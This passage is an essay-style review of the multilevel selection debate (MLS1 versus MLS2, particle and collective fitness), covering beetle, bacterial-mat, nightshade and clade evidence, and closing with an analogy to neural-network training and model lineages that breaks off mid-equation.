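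On this account, it is a fact that ant colonies are a level of selection and half-colonies are not. But there is no further fact about whether selection on colonies is MLS1 or MLS2, since one can track it by counting either ants or colonies. Bourrat still thinks the distinction points to something important, namely whether collectives really reproduce or new collectives are only a by-product of their particles reproducing. Okasha and Boucher could agree that this is a question of fact, and it is close to the question they had wanted to use MLS2 to answer.

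## Whether MLS1 is selection of groups at all

Everyone in this dispute agrees that altruists lose share within both temporary groups but rise from 50 to 55 per cent overall. They first disagree about what these numbers describe. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson see selection of groups overcoming selection of individuals. Boucher sees only selection of individuals, some of whom are grouped with more altruists than others. Okasha allows that both descriptions may be correct.

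### Sober and Wilson's two forces

In their 1998 book, Sober and Wilson treated the difference in productivity between such groups, here 5.2 against 2.8 offspring per member, as a causal process in its own right. Altruism spreads if this process is stronger than the selection within groups that opposes it. Sober still treats multilevel selection as a theory about causes in *Natural Selection and Multilevel Selection as Causal Theories* (2024).

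Altruists leave 4.4 offspring on average and selfish organisms 3.6, so a critic could conclude that altruism spread because altruists are fitter individuals. Sober and Wilson call this inference the "averaging fallacy". Boucher reports that they compare it to explaining an object's path by the net force on it while ignoring the separate forces. If one person pushes a cart east and another pushes it west with less force, we can correctly predict from the net force that the cart will roll east, but we can't tell that two people were pushing.

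Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths replied in 1999 that an individualist can keep the separate forces. They imagined beavers that differ in how willing they are to help build a dam. A beaver's fitness depends on how many of its companions build and on whether it does any of the work itself. The altruist example has the same structure:

| | Offspring each | Number of organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, among altruists | 6 | 2 |
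| Altruist, among altruists | 5 | 8 |
| Selfish, among the selfish | 3 | 8 |
| Altruist, among the selfish | 2 | 2 |

A selfish organism among altruists has the highest fitness, but only two organisms are in that position. Most altruists live with other altruists and most selfish organisms live with other selfish ones, so altruists do better on average. The table lists only the fitnesses of individuals, yet it shows both the altruists' disadvantage within each group and the benefit of living in an altruistic group.

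Sober and Wilson replied that even this version cannot settle what they call the basic question, whether a trait can evolve by benefiting whole groups even if it is neutral or harmful within them. This seems wrong, because the table shows the answer. An individualist who reports only the averages of 4.4 and 3.6 does commit the fallacy Sober and Wilson allege, but Sterelny and Griffiths do not.

Sober and Wilson are willing to accept individualist models, provided that people regard them as another way of representing group selection. Boucher calls this "pluralism in name only". It assumes that group selection has occurred, which individualists deny. An individualist could equally well accept group models as another way of representing selection among individuals.

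Wilson and Sober also argued, as Clarke recounts, that an organism is itself a group of cells, so a biologist who accepts selection of organisms already accepts selection of some groups. This refutes the claim that groups can never be selected. It gives weaker support to the claim that temporary groups of altruists are selected, because those groups, unlike organisms, do not produce offspring groups.

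### Two meanings of "individual selection"

Much of the disagreement comes from two definitions of individual selection. Sober and Wilson (2011), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, say that individual selection occurs when fitness varies within groups, and group selection when it varies among them. Their opponents compare individuals across the whole population and treat the group as part of each individual's environment. Individual selection works against the altruists in the example by Sober and Wilson's definition, but favours them by their opponents' definition.

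The definitions differ most when every group is uniform. With the same fitness rule as before, each member of an all-altruist group leaves six offspring and each member of an all-selfish group leaves two. Fitness doesn't vary within any group, so for Sober and Wilson there is no individual selection, and altruism spreads only by group selection. Someone who compares individuals across the population will say individual selection strongly favours altruists.

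Sober and Wilson use this case against Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen. In 2009 Gardner and Grafen argued that the individual is always a unit of adaptation, because selection leads organisms to maximise their inclusive fitness, which includes their effects on the reproduction of relatives. Sober and Wilson object that this argument violates what they call Williams' Principle, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. If individual selection never occurred in the uniform groups, altruism there cannot be an adaptation of individuals.

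The objection works against Gardner and Grafen because they too use the Price equation to separate individual selection from group selection. Someone who defines individual selection across the whole population can avoid it, because by that definition individual selection did occur, so the principle allows altruism to be an adaptation of individuals.

Both definitions have drawbacks. The population-wide one counts every case in which a heritable trait of individuals spreads by selection as individual selection, so saying that altruism evolved that way is hardly informative. Wilson and Sober complained in the 1990s that "overextended definitions" of this sort had misled a generation of biologists into thinking that selection almost never acts on groups. Nesse (1994) replied that nobody was disputing whether groups could be vehicles of selection. Nesse accepted that a gene can spread by benefiting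 a group even while it lowers the inclusive fitness of its bearers, but thought that this required very restricted conditions. How often those conditions occur is an empirical question under either definition.

The drawback of Sober and Wilson's definition is that, taken alone, it implies group selection even among herds that merely happen to contain faster or slower animals. They again avoid this result by counting only trait groups, whose members affect one another's fitness.

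Group selection does not always produce a group adaptation. Selection within groups can be strong enough to eliminate altruism even though group selection is acting throughout, and it would be absurd to call the resulting selfishness an adaptation of groups. Sober and Wilson therefore compare the outcome with two extremes. Group selection alone would produce the group optimum, which here is a population of altruists. Selection within groups alone would produce the individual optimum, a population of selfish organisms. Altruism is a group adaptation if the population ends up at or near the group optimum. Sober and Wilson leave open what to call a population that settles near the middle.

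### Okasha's room for both descriptions

Okasha leaves room for local pluralism because the individual and group descriptions of MLS1 are interchangeable. As Boucher notes, Okasha says only that this pluralism is possible, not that it is correct. Okasha also holds that MLS1 is a real causal process, but people can agree that the process has occurred and still disagree about whether it was selection of groups.

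Okasha is inclined to call MLS1 selection of groups. His first reason is that the biologists who built these models thought they were modelling group selection, and it would be unfortunate if all of them were wrong. He admits that this isn't decisive, and Boucher replies that other biologists have always read the same models as individual selection. His second reason is that explaining the spread of altruists also helps to explain what groups are like. This test is too weak, because in the deer example selection for fast deer makes herds faster, and Okasha does not call that selection of herds.

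Sterelny and Griffiths defended local pluralism more directly. They asked which things are interactors, things that interact with their environment as wholes in a way that affects which genes get copied. Organisms are interactors regardless of a biologist's interests, and ant colonies probably are too. But a biologist can correctly treat a beaver family or a troop of baboons as either one interactor or a collection of interactors.

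Boucher argues that this position is unstable. If organisms really have the property of being interactors, it seems a baboon troop must either have that property or lack it. The individualist is wrong if the troop has it and right if the troop lacks it, in which case "selection of troops" is at best a useful fiction. Calling troops borderline cases would not help Sterelny and Griffiths, because it would then be a fact that troops are borderline, whereas they allow a biologist to treat a troop either as a full interactor or as not an interactor at all. Boucher compares them to a physicist who believes that electrons exist but that there is no fact about whether protons do.

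The comparison is unfair, because the physicist has no reason to treat electrons and protons differently, while the local pluralist can point to the interchangeable descriptions. A closer parallel from physics is that some questions about motion have answers only relative to a frame of reference, such as whether a train is moving steadily past a platform or the platform past the train, while others have the same answer in every frame, such as whether the train is braking. Physicists don't find this incoherent. Local pluralism might still be false, but being a mixed view does not make it unstable.

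### Boucher's case for particle selection

Boucher goes beyond the instability argument, offering three reasons for thinking that MLS1 is always selection of particles and that the group description is a convenient fiction. His view is unusual among people who accept selection at many levels. Most others who deny that MLS1 is group selection want to do without group selection altogether, but Boucher accepts it for species and ant colonies.

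Boucher's first reason is that a collective's fitness in MLS1 reduces to the fitness of its particles. The altruistic group's fitness of 5.2, for example, is only the average of eight fives and two sixes. Biologists who study species selection all require that species differ in fitness2, and Boucher thinks the same requirement should apply at every level if species are just one level among many. He admits that he may seem to be assuming his conclusion.

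The worry is justified. Species selection requires fitness2 because palaeontologists want to explain how many species there are of each kind, an aim that biologists who study altruism do not share. A number can also be reduced without reducing the causes behind it. The 5.2 follows arithmetically from the fives and sixes, but the members leave five or six offspring, rather than two or three, because of who else is in the group. Boucher himself allows the average body size of a horse species to be a cause at the species level, so it is not obvious why an average cannot also be an effect.

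Sober and Wilson (2005) make a similar point about traits in *On Group Selection and Methodological Individualism*. Even if the beliefs and desires of a group's members fully explain its behaviour, it remains open whether the behaviour evolved by natural selection and whether group selection was involved.

Boucher's second reason is that collectives in MLS1 don't reproduce. Selection at a level requires heritable differences in fitness at that level, but temporary groups have no offspring groups to inherit anything. Boucher considers three replies. Sober and Wilson say that such groups do reproduce, but this would erase the difference between MLS1 and MLS2. Okasha suggests measuring heritability by how closely a group resembles the set of individuals it produces, which Boucher calls ad hoc. Sober proposed in 1987 that heritability among the particles is enough, but Boucher objects that this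 gives up Lewontin's conditions.

Okasha's measure at least has a definite value. The groups with 80 and 20 per cent altruists leave offspring that are 77 and 14 per cent altruists, so the resemblance is close. But it comes entirely from individuals resembling their own parents, and it disappears as soon as the offspring mix. Sober's proposal seems better, and accepting it means giving up less than Boucher supposes. The evolving population in MLS1 consists of particles, which meet all of Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions do not specify what makes one particle fitter than another.

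A thing can be selected, in the ordinary sense, without reproducing. If a gardener keeps seed only from the trays with the highest total yield, then mixes it before sowing new trays, the gardener has selected trays even though no tray has offspring trays. Plants that don't shade their neighbours may spread as a result. Boucher could answer that something isn't a level of selection just because it affects the fitness of particles. A frosty hillside lowers the fitness of every plant on it, and nobody calls this selection on hillsides. But a tray's yield depends on which plants are in it, while the frost would be the same whatever grew there.

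The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four questions that authors often combine when they ask about the unit of selection. Two of them are which things get copied and which things interact with the environment. So groups might be interactors in MLS1 even though only individuals get copied. But Elisabeth Lloyd, whom Boucher quotes, counts only the individuals as interactors.

### Groups and neighbourhoods

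Boucher's third reason is that MLS1 doesn't require collectives. He takes the argument from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who developed an idea of John Maynard Smith's. Suppose organisms settle on a lattice and each affects only its immediate neighbours. Altruism can still evolve if altruists tend to settle next to one another. Every organism has its own neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods overlap, so they can't compete with one another as groups might.

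In a small example, eight organisms stand in a circle, four altruists in a row followed by four selfish organisms. Without any altruism, each would leave two offspring. An altruist leaves one fewer and enables each of its two neighbours to leave two more. The two altruists in the middle of their row then leave five offspring each, and the two at the ends leave three. The selfish organisms next to an altruist leave four each, and the other two leave two. Altruists therefore leave 16 of the 28 offspring, and their share of the population rises from 50 to 57 per cent. If altruists and selfish organisms alternate around the circle, each altruist leaves only one offspring and each selfish organism leaves six, so the altruists' share falls to 14 per cent. The outcome depends on who stands next to whom, even though the organisms don't form groups.

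Boucher concludes that MLS1 cannot fundamentally be selection of collectives. The argument shows that altruism can evolve without groups, but that doesn't rule out groups affecting its evolution in populations that have them.

If b₂, the effect of the group's average on its members' fitness, is not zero, that is evidence that an organism's companions affect its fitness, but not that it matters whether they form a bounded group. The circle contains no groups, yet if a biologist replaced the group's average with the average of an organism's neighbours, the neighbours' effect would not be zero either.

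The boundary sometimes matters. Suppose a beaver dam holds only if at least six beavers in the same pond work on it, and that it then protects every beaver in the pond. A beaver whose nearest neighbours all build gains nothing if only five beavers in the pond build. An experimenter could keep a beaver's nearest neighbours the same and change the number of builders elsewhere in the pond. If this changed the beaver's fitness, a description in terms of neighbours would leave out one of the causes. Boucher's third reason would fail for that population, but it would remain strong where each organism affects only those next to it.

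### What measurement could settle

Experiments could settle several of these points. An experimenter could test whether a group's character affects its members by changing an organism's companions but not the organism itself. Counting offspring would then show whether the resulting differences between groups are large enough to spread a trait that is disadvantageous within each group. Researchers could also observe whether new groups have identifiable parent groups.

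In the altruist example, we already know that companions matter, that the differences between groups are large enough, and that the groups have no offspring. Sober and Wilson would still call this group selection, and Boucher would still deny it, because they disagree about what "selection at a level" means. For Sober and Wilson, it is enough that groups differ in productivity because of who is in them. Boucher also requires that groups leave offspring groups. Whether a population meets either requirement is a matter of fact, but no measurement can show which requirement should define "selection at a level".

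Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, treat part of the debate as a disagreement over which processes to describe in terms of selection at several levels. Sterelny finds the debate ambiguous between interaction in general and the narrower idea of a vehicle, which is modelled on the organism. Beavers that share a dam interact in ways that affect their fitness, but their family is not much like an organism.

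Okasha's local pluralism is roughly right about the altruists, but because the two sides agree about the causes and differ over a word, not because nature lacks the relevant facts. They would disagree about the facts if one of them claimed that groups had no effect on fitness, or that temporary groups could evolve everything that reproducing groups can.

The claim about temporary groups would probably be false. Suppose groups do best with five builders and five guards. A temporary group with this mix leaves many offspring, but they disperse and join others at random, so one of their new groups may have nine builders and one guard. If groups instead founded new groups with the same mix, that mix could spread. Boucher's requirement that groups reproduce therefore marks a real difference in what groups can evolve, even if it doesn't show that temporary groups are never selected.

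## Whether the two counts come apart in nature

Groups that found new groups might still do so only in proportion to the success of their members. Okasha thinks the two kinds of success become independent during an evolutionary transition in individuality. Bourrat thinks they can't stay independent for long, except possibly in species. Biologists have relevant evidence from algae, beetles, bacteria, plants and fossils, but answering the question requires counting particles and collectives over the same period, which they have rarely done.

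### Three stages of a transition

The three stages in Okasha's account of a transition, which builds on Michod's models, differ in how the two collective fitnesses are related. In the first stage they are equal. If every group has ten cells and each cell in one group leaves two offspring, the 20 offspring form two new groups, so the group's fitness is 2 whether one averages over its cells or counts its offspring groups. In the second stage the two fitnesses are only proportional. If new groups have five cells on average, the same 20 offspring form four groups, but a group that left twice as many cells would still found twice as many groups. By the third stage the two fitnesses are independent, so one can no longer infer the number of offspring groups from the number of offspring cells.

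Bourrat illustrates the stages with the volvocine algae, which range from the single-celled *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* to the multicellular *Volvox carteri*. None of these species is now going through a transition, but biologists use the simpler ones as stand-ins for the ancestors of the complex ones. The first groups probably formed because cells that lived together were less likely to be eaten by predators. Later, some cells specialised in maintaining the colony and others in reproduction. In *Volvox* this division of labour is complete, and colonies reproduce as colonies.

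Michod and Nedelcu wrote in 2003 that group fitness "becomes decoupled from the fitness of its lower-level components" during such a transition. In Michod's models, some genes change how a group develops, for example by setting reproductive cells aside early or suppressing selfish cells. When these genes spread, the group's cells divide more slowly on average, while the group's fitness rises. *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* presents the models as hypotheses about how MLS1 gives way to MLS2.

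Two fitnesses can be called "decoupled" without being independent. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, found that writers who use the term usually require only that the two fitnesses change in opposite directions or become less closely correlated. A stricter version requires that they stop being proportional. So evidence of decoupling in the looser sense would not establish Okasha's third stage.

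### What a cell would do alone

Critics took Michod to mean that a cell in a fully integrated colony has zero fitness. Godfrey-Smith and Bourrat objected that this cannot be true of its actual fitness, and Okasha had already thought it too strict a condition for a completed transition. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, reply that the models were always about counterfactual fitness, the fitness a cell would have if it lived alone. A cell that puts all its effort into reproduction and none into survival would do badly alone, but it can do well next to a cell that puts all its effort into survival.

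They use this idea to divide up selection in groups whose cells are all alike, where contextual analysis fails. Let w be a cell's actual fitness and u its counterfactual fitness. If offspring copy their parents exactly, then

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(u, z) + Cov(w − u, z).

The first term is the change that would have happened without groups, which Shelton and Michod call global individual selection. The second is the additional change due to living in groups.

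Suppose half the cells in a population are generalists, half are specialists, and each colony contains only one kind. A generalist leaves three offspring whether it lives alone or in a colony. A specialist leaves five in a colony but would leave only one if it lived alone. With z equal to 1 for specialists and 0 for generalists, the first term is −0.5 and the second is 1.0. Their sum divided by the mean fitness of 4 is 0.125, so specialists rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent of the cells. For the deer in the earlier example, the second term would be zero because a deer leaves as many fawns outside its herd as in it. The method therefore identifies by-products even when every group is uniform.

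In Shelton and Michod's model, z is the share of its resources that an algal cell puts into growth. A solitary cell does best with an intermediate value, because growing faster also makes it more likely to die. Cells in larger colonies die less often, so their best value is different. As cells adapt to life in colonies, u can fall to zero while w remains high, which Shelton and Michod now call decoupling.

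This claim differs from Okasha's because u is not the fitness of any existing cell. Shelton and Michod accept that in these models a group's fitness always equals that of its cells. The models therefore support the view that there is a fact about whether groups affect their members, but they don't contain a case in which fitness2 varies independently of particle fitness. Testing the models would require measuring u in real cells, and Bourrat and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to do this. An experimenter could shake a culture to stop groups from forming, or engineer cells that cannot stick together, but it is unclear how closely the fitness of those cells would match u.

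### Beetle populations with offspring

In an experiment published in 1976, Wade carried out MLS2 with flour beetles before anyone had named it. Each treatment had 48 populations. Wade started each population with 16 adults and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment, he divided the largest population into as many new populations of 16 as it could supply, then did the same with the next largest, and continued until he again had 48. In another, he started with the smallest population and worked upward. In a control treatment, every population founded exactly one new one, so populations could not outcompete each other.

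Selection within populations made the control populations shrink. In the treatments where Wade selected populations for their size, population size responded within three or four generations and at times differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. Flour beetles eat eggs and pupae, including those of their own species, so a population's size depends partly on how its members treat each other.

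This was MLS2, since whole populations either died out or founded new ones, and each new population had a single parent. The two counts were always proportional because every new population received 16 beetles, which fixed s in the earlier equation N = C × s. In the treatment that favoured small populations, one with 32 adults on day 37 could found two new populations while one with 200 founded none. The larger population had more beetles that day, but Wade discarded them, so after the transfer it had neither beetles nor offspring populations.

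The experiment is good evidence that selection among reproducing groups can change a group character quickly, even when selection within the groups opposes the change. It cannot test whether fitness2 is independent of particle fitness, because its design made the two proportional. It also doesn't show how often such selection happens outside a laboratory. To estimate that, biologists would need to know how often wild populations die out, how many new populations they start, and whether each new one usually comes from one parent population or several.

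### Bacterial mats that reproduce through cheats

*Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment designed to observe an early stage of the transition to multicellularity in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. When the bacterium grows in a tube of still broth, mutants appear that produce a glue, and their cells form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Making the glue takes resources that a cell could use to grow. Smooth cells that have stopped making it soon arise within the mat, share the oxygen and multiply until the mat collapses.

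Hammerschmidt and colleagues made these cheats the mat's means of reproduction. They let each mat grow for six days, then collected its smooth cells and grew them in fresh broth for three days, during which some had to mutate back into mat-formers. They started the next mat from a single colony of the most common mat-forming type. A line died out if its mat collapsed, if the mat produced no smooth cells, or if the smooth cells produced no new mat-formers.

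In a first trial, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth cycle. The researchers then divided another 120 lines into 15 populations of eight and replaced each line that failed with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population. About five of the eight lines in each population needed replacing every cycle. After ten cycles, all 15 populations still had living lines.

A second set of 120 lines went through the same procedure, except that the researchers removed the cheats and each new mat came directly from mat-forming cells. They then compared the evolved bacteria of each regime with their ancestors. They measured line fitness as the number of offspring mats a line left in competition with a marked strain, and cell fitness as the number of cells in a mat after six days.

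| | Cheats carry the line on | Cheats removed |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitness | Rose (P = 0.039) | Rose (P < 0.0001) |
| Cell fitness | Fell (P = 0.0027) | Rose (P = 0.036) |
| Ability to produce smooth cells | Rose | Fell |

When the cheats were removed, lines did better because their cells did better, and Hammerschmidt and colleagues accept that this improvement can be a by-product of selection among cells. When the cheats carried the line on to the next generation of mats, lines left more mats even though each mat held fewer cells. The best predictor of a line's success was how reliably it switched from mat-forming to smooth cells; how well its cells competed did not predict success.

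The most successful line evolved a genetic switch. A mutation in *mutS*, a gene that affects how often other genes mutate, made a run of seven guanines (one of the four letters of DNA) in another gene unstable. Gaining an eighth guanine turned glue production off, and losing it turned production back on. When the researchers restored the original *mutS*, the line switched more slowly and less reliably. The switch arose in a single line and spread to all eight places in its population as other lines failed, which is MLS2 selection among collectives.

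### The same bacteria without decoupling

Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of lines had decoupled from the fitness of cells. Eight years later, three of the four experimenters, Hammerschmidt, Rose and Paul Rainey, joined Bourrat and Guilhem Doulcier in rejecting that conclusion. They argue that the experiment measured the two fitnesses over different events. The experimenters counted offspring mats over a whole nine-day cycle, but they counted cells inside a mat that was only six days old.

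In an invented example, eight ancestral mats have 100 million cells each on day six, and eight evolved mats have 60 million each. Two of the ancestral mats and six of the evolved mats complete the cycle, and each of these founds two new mats.

| | Ancestral mats | Cells in them | Evolved mats | Cells in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day six of the first cycle | 8 | 800 million | 8 | 480 million |
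| Day six of the second cycle | 4 | 400 million | 12 | 720 million |

The cell and mat counts agree when both cover the whole cycle. Ancestral mats and ancestral cells both fall by half, while evolved mats and evolved cells both increase by half. The counts seem to conflict when cells are compared only inside a mat, where ancestral cells do better and outnumber evolved cells by five to three.

Bourrat and colleagues prove a general version of this for collectives that grow, shrink, die and release single-particle offspring at fixed rates. After enough time, the proportions of small and large collectives stop changing, and particles and collectives then multiply by the same factor, whose natural logarithm is the fitness of both. Like Bourrat's general argument, the proof does not rule out differences before the proportions settle.

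They are right about the measurement, but correcting it does not remove the evidence for selection among lines. The two regimes used the same bacteria, bottleneck and replacement of failed lines, and differed only in which type of cell passed through the bottleneck. The ability to switch increased in one regime and decreased in the other. A mat whose cells could not switch left no offspring, however many cells it had. On the whole, the experiment supports Okasha and Boucher on whether a process occurred among the lines, and Bourrat on whether the fitness of lines separated from that of cells.

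A defender of a cell-level explanation can still point out that individual cells carry the *mutS* mutation. But the mutation did not help cells multiply within the current mat, so its benefit comes only through the line's next mat. To measure the effect under each count, researchers would have to track the cells and mats of both types together over several complete cycles. Bourrat and colleagues say that practical difficulties make this almost impossible for even one cycle.

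Later experiments support the view that it matters how lines compete. In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues let cells from different lines compete intensely during the dispersal phase between mats. This favoured faster cell growth over traits that helped the group. The transition therefore depends on keeping lines separate during dispersal as well as while they form mats.

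*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced populations of the same species to alternate repeatedly between two ecological states. In one lineage, a regulatory gene evolved a short repeated sequence that mutated very easily and worked as a reversible switch. The review presents this as proof that selection can favour the capacity to adapt. The experiment is also a second case in which lineages benefited from a high mutation rate at a particular place in their DNA. But it doesn't show that lineage fitness was independent of cell fitness, because a lineage that fails to adapt also loses its cells.

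### Breaking a trade-off

Bourrat and colleagues prefer to explain transitions by traits rather than by transfers of fitness. In their model, a cell divides its effort between keeping its group alive and making the group grow. A cell living alone does best if it puts no effort into group survival. A group does better if its cells put in some effort, because a group that dies early leaves few offspring. As a population of groups evolves towards the best division of effort, the fitness of the whole life cycle rises while the fitness that the cells would have alone falls. This happens only because the traits that are best for a cell living alone differ from those that are best in a group, even though it looks like a transfer of fitness from cells to groups.

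They support this with yeast that forms snowflake-shaped clusters. Round cells are best for a free-living yeast, while elongated cells pack better into a cluster. If elongated cells had also been best for free-living yeast, clusters of initially round cells would still have evolved elongated ones, so the loss of solitary fitness cannot drive the change.

In an extended version of the model, most mutations that improve survival reduce growth, but rare ones improve both. The population first evolves quickly along this trade-off, then escapes it more slowly. Bourrat and colleagues propose this escape as a sign that a transition is under way.

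Cyanobacteria provide a natural example. They use light to make food, which releases oxygen, and many also fix nitrogen from the air with an enzyme that oxygen disables. Some single-celled species solve this problem by fixing nitrogen at night. *Anabaena* forms filaments in which some cells specialize in fixing nitrogen and exchange it for carbon compounds from their neighbours, so the filament can make food from light and fix nitrogen at the same time.

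In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, most evolved lines left more mats but had fewer cells in each. Two of the 14 lines that the researchers could test left more mats without having fewer cells. Bourrat and colleagues attribute this to the *mutS* switch, although the 2014 experiment had identified the switch in only one of the 15 populations. Two exceptional lines are not much evidence, and Bourrat and colleagues call for better statistical methods to identify such lines. They also accept that organisms break trade-offs outside transitions, for instance when new body plans evolve. Breaking a trade-off is a useful sign of a transition only where groups already exist and persist.

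This approach doesn't decide between Okasha and Bourrat. Okasha could say that lines which escaped the trade-off were selected as lines, and Bourrat could say that their cells were also fitter over the whole cycle. The advantage of the approach is that both can agree on how to measure persistence and cell number. They would still need an experiment that changed the reliability of switching while keeping cell number the same, to find out how much each contributes to founding new mats.

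### Nightshades that cannot fertilise themselves

Bourrat allows that species may be an exception, and one of the best-studied cases comes from the nightshade family, which includes potatoes and tomatoes. Many of its species are self-incompatible, meaning that a plant rejects its own pollen. Species often lose this ability and seldom if ever regain it. A plant that can fertilise itself produces seed even without a mate nearby, and it can still send pollen to other plants. Selection among plants should therefore often favour plants that can fertilise themselves, which raises the question of why self-incompatible species are still common.

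In 2010 Emma Goldberg and colleagues proposed species selection as the answer. They fitted a statistical model to an evolutionary tree of the family to estimate how often species with and without self-incompatibility split, die out and change from one state to the other. Self-compatible species split more often, but they died out so much more often that self-incompatible species had the higher net rate of increase. Selection among species thus offset the tendency of individual species to become self-compatible.

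This fits Boucher's description of selection at two levels in opposite directions, and the species count is much better documented than in the invented horse example. But the study does not compare the number of species with the number of plants. A species that dies out loses all its plants, so self-compatible plants might also leave fewer descendants over millions of years. Bourrat made the same reply about sexual and asexual organisms. To show that the counts diverge, researchers would need to estimate the numbers of species and plants of each type over the same period.

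In 2015 Daniel Rabosky and Goldberg herself showed that the statistical method often finds that a character affects the rate at which species split when it has no such effect. The method compares a model in which the rates depend on the character with one in which all species have the same rates. If rates vary for some other reason, the first model may fit better simply because it allows some variation. The method also has to infer extinction from the shape of a tree of living species, which contains no direct record of extinct ones.

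Later models deal with part of this problem by including an unobserved factor that can also change the rates. When Rosana Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues, again including Goldberg, applied such models to the nightshades in 2019, the best explanation combined the breeding system with an unobserved factor. The evidence still supported species selection under this harder test, but self-incompatibility no longer explained the whole pattern. It is unclear whether self-incompatibility causes the difference or accompanies something else that does. Even if it is the cause, the nightshades are better evidence that selection can act among species than that species fitness is independent of plant fitness.

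### Clades that persist without reproducing

Some biologists want to extend selection to clades, groups of an ancestor and all its descendants, such as the mammals. A clade can gain species or die out, but it cannot have offspring clades the way a colony has offspring colonies, because any new branch remains part of it. All clades therefore have a fitness2 of zero. Okasha dismissed selection of clades by survival alone as uninteresting. Without reproduction, the population of clades can only shrink, and selection has no new variants from which to build complex adaptations.

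The biologist Ford Doolittle replies that growth can take the place of reproduction. As a clade gains species, it also gains new variants, some of which may help it last longer. Neto and Doolittle (2022), in *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence*, develop this idea with a thought experiment about a chemostat, a vessel in which fresh broth flows in as old broth and cells flow out. The vessel holds a billion bacteria descended from one cell. Each bacterium and all its descendants form a subclone. Because cells keep washing out, all but one of the billion subclones eventually disappear, although no subclone has reproduced.

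If one subclone wins because a mutation makes its cells divide faster, its success looks like a cross-level by-product. Neto and Doolittle accept that the subclone's success depends on its cells, but argue that the higher-level explanation is still useful because many different mutations could have produced the same faster growth. A conventionalist could accept this argument, since it is about explanation.

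They have a better case for a separate process in subclones with a high mutation rate. Most mutations are harmful, so the cells may usually be at a disadvantage. But a subclone that produces many variants may produce one that can survive a change in conditions. The subclone's persistence would then depend on the variety among its cells, which no single cell has. Mutation caused by unstable DNA was also useful to lineages in the *Pseudomonas* experiments, though the experimenters had set up the changes that made it useful.

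For clades in nature, Neto and Doolittle cite a 2020 study by Knope and colleagues of 30,074 living and 19,992 fossil genera of marine animals. Clades whose members lived in many different ways survived better, especially during mass extinctions. Those extinctions mainly struck clades with many genera that lived in similar ways, so having many genera was not enough to protect a clade. Ecological variety is a property of the clade, not of any of its species, which makes it one of the better candidates for a cause above the species level.

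A simpler explanation, however, is that a varied clade is more likely to contain at least one species that can survive a particular disaster, and that species might have survived just as well in a uniform clade. To test between these explanations, palaeontologists could compare how well similar species survived in varied and uniform clades. If they survived equally well in both, variety would help the clade only by spreading its risks across species. That could still explain why one clade outlasts another through many different disasters, but it would not show that variety makes any particular species safer.

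Recent work extends persistence selection beyond clades. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, apply it to simulated versions of the cycles that move chemical elements through living things and their surroundings. The simulation can show how such selection might work, but not that it has happened on Earth. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) goes further and treats Lewontin's conditions as one of several recipes for adaptation. Its other examples include clonal organisms, neural networks and Gaia, the Earth and its living things as one system.

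If persistence is enough for selection, Damuth and Heisler's two counts do not cover every case, because a collective may be selected without leaving offspring collectives. But even under this broader definition, a collective's survival still depends on its members. For example, a clade dies out when its last species does. The fossil record of marine animals shows which clades survived, but testing whether a clade's survival is independent of the number of organisms in it would also require knowing how that number changed over the same period.

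## Components, models and model lineages in AI development

AI development has small units inside larger ones. A model contains components, such as artificial neurons, modules made of many neurons, and adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model. A model also belongs to a lineage if developers made it from an earlier model, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. A model is therefore a collective, or larger unit, relative to its neurons and a particle, or smaller unit, relative to its lineage. A program that copies models can log every copy, whereas palaeontologists rarely learn how many young an extinct animal left.

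No known published work applies Damuth and Heisler's distinction to components, models and model lineages together. Applying it to them is an analogy that holds only where something reproduces. Dalla Riva's *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, treating small language models as laboratory organisms. Its results for a single trained model do not require a population. For lineages of models, Dalla Riva adds explicit assumptions of heredity, variation and selection, and concludes that competition would favour models that distinguish the situations their training text distinguishes. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies multilevel selection one level higher, to firms and the governance of AI.

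The terms MLS1 and MLS2 already have a different meaning in computing. Grudniewski and Sobey's *cMLSGA* (2021) describes a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for good solutions to a problem by copying and varying the best ones so far. It sorts the candidate solutions into collectives. Every few generations it eliminates the worst collective and refills it with solutions from the others. In their MLS1, a collective's score is an aggregate of its members' scores. In their MLS2, the program scores collectives and members by different standards. For example, it might select bridge designs by weight within a collective and select between collectives by cost. Damuth and Heisler's MLS2 instead requires counting the offspring collectives that each collective produces. A program could let whole collectives produce new ones even if it used the same standard for collectives and members. But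 a collective refilled from several others has no single parent, whatever standards the program uses.

### Gradient descent leaves every weight with one successor

Most of what a neural network can do comes from gradient descent. The network turns inputs into outputs using numbers called weights, and a training program measures how bad the outputs are. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would make the outputs better or worse. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction of improvement and repeats this many times.

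The Price equation shows why training is not selection among a model's weights. Suppose a model has three weights, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and one step of training changes them to 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Their mean rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Each weight has exactly one successor, so all have the same fitness, and the covariance between fitness and character is zero. The whole rise of 0.1 is therefore in the transmission term. The same is true of neurons, because the network has the same neurons before and after the step. An engineer who deletes the least useful neurons creates differences in survival, but the remaining neurons do not multiply, so their population can only shrink.

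A result by Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, might seem to contradict this. Frank shows that gradient descent and natural selection share the form

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

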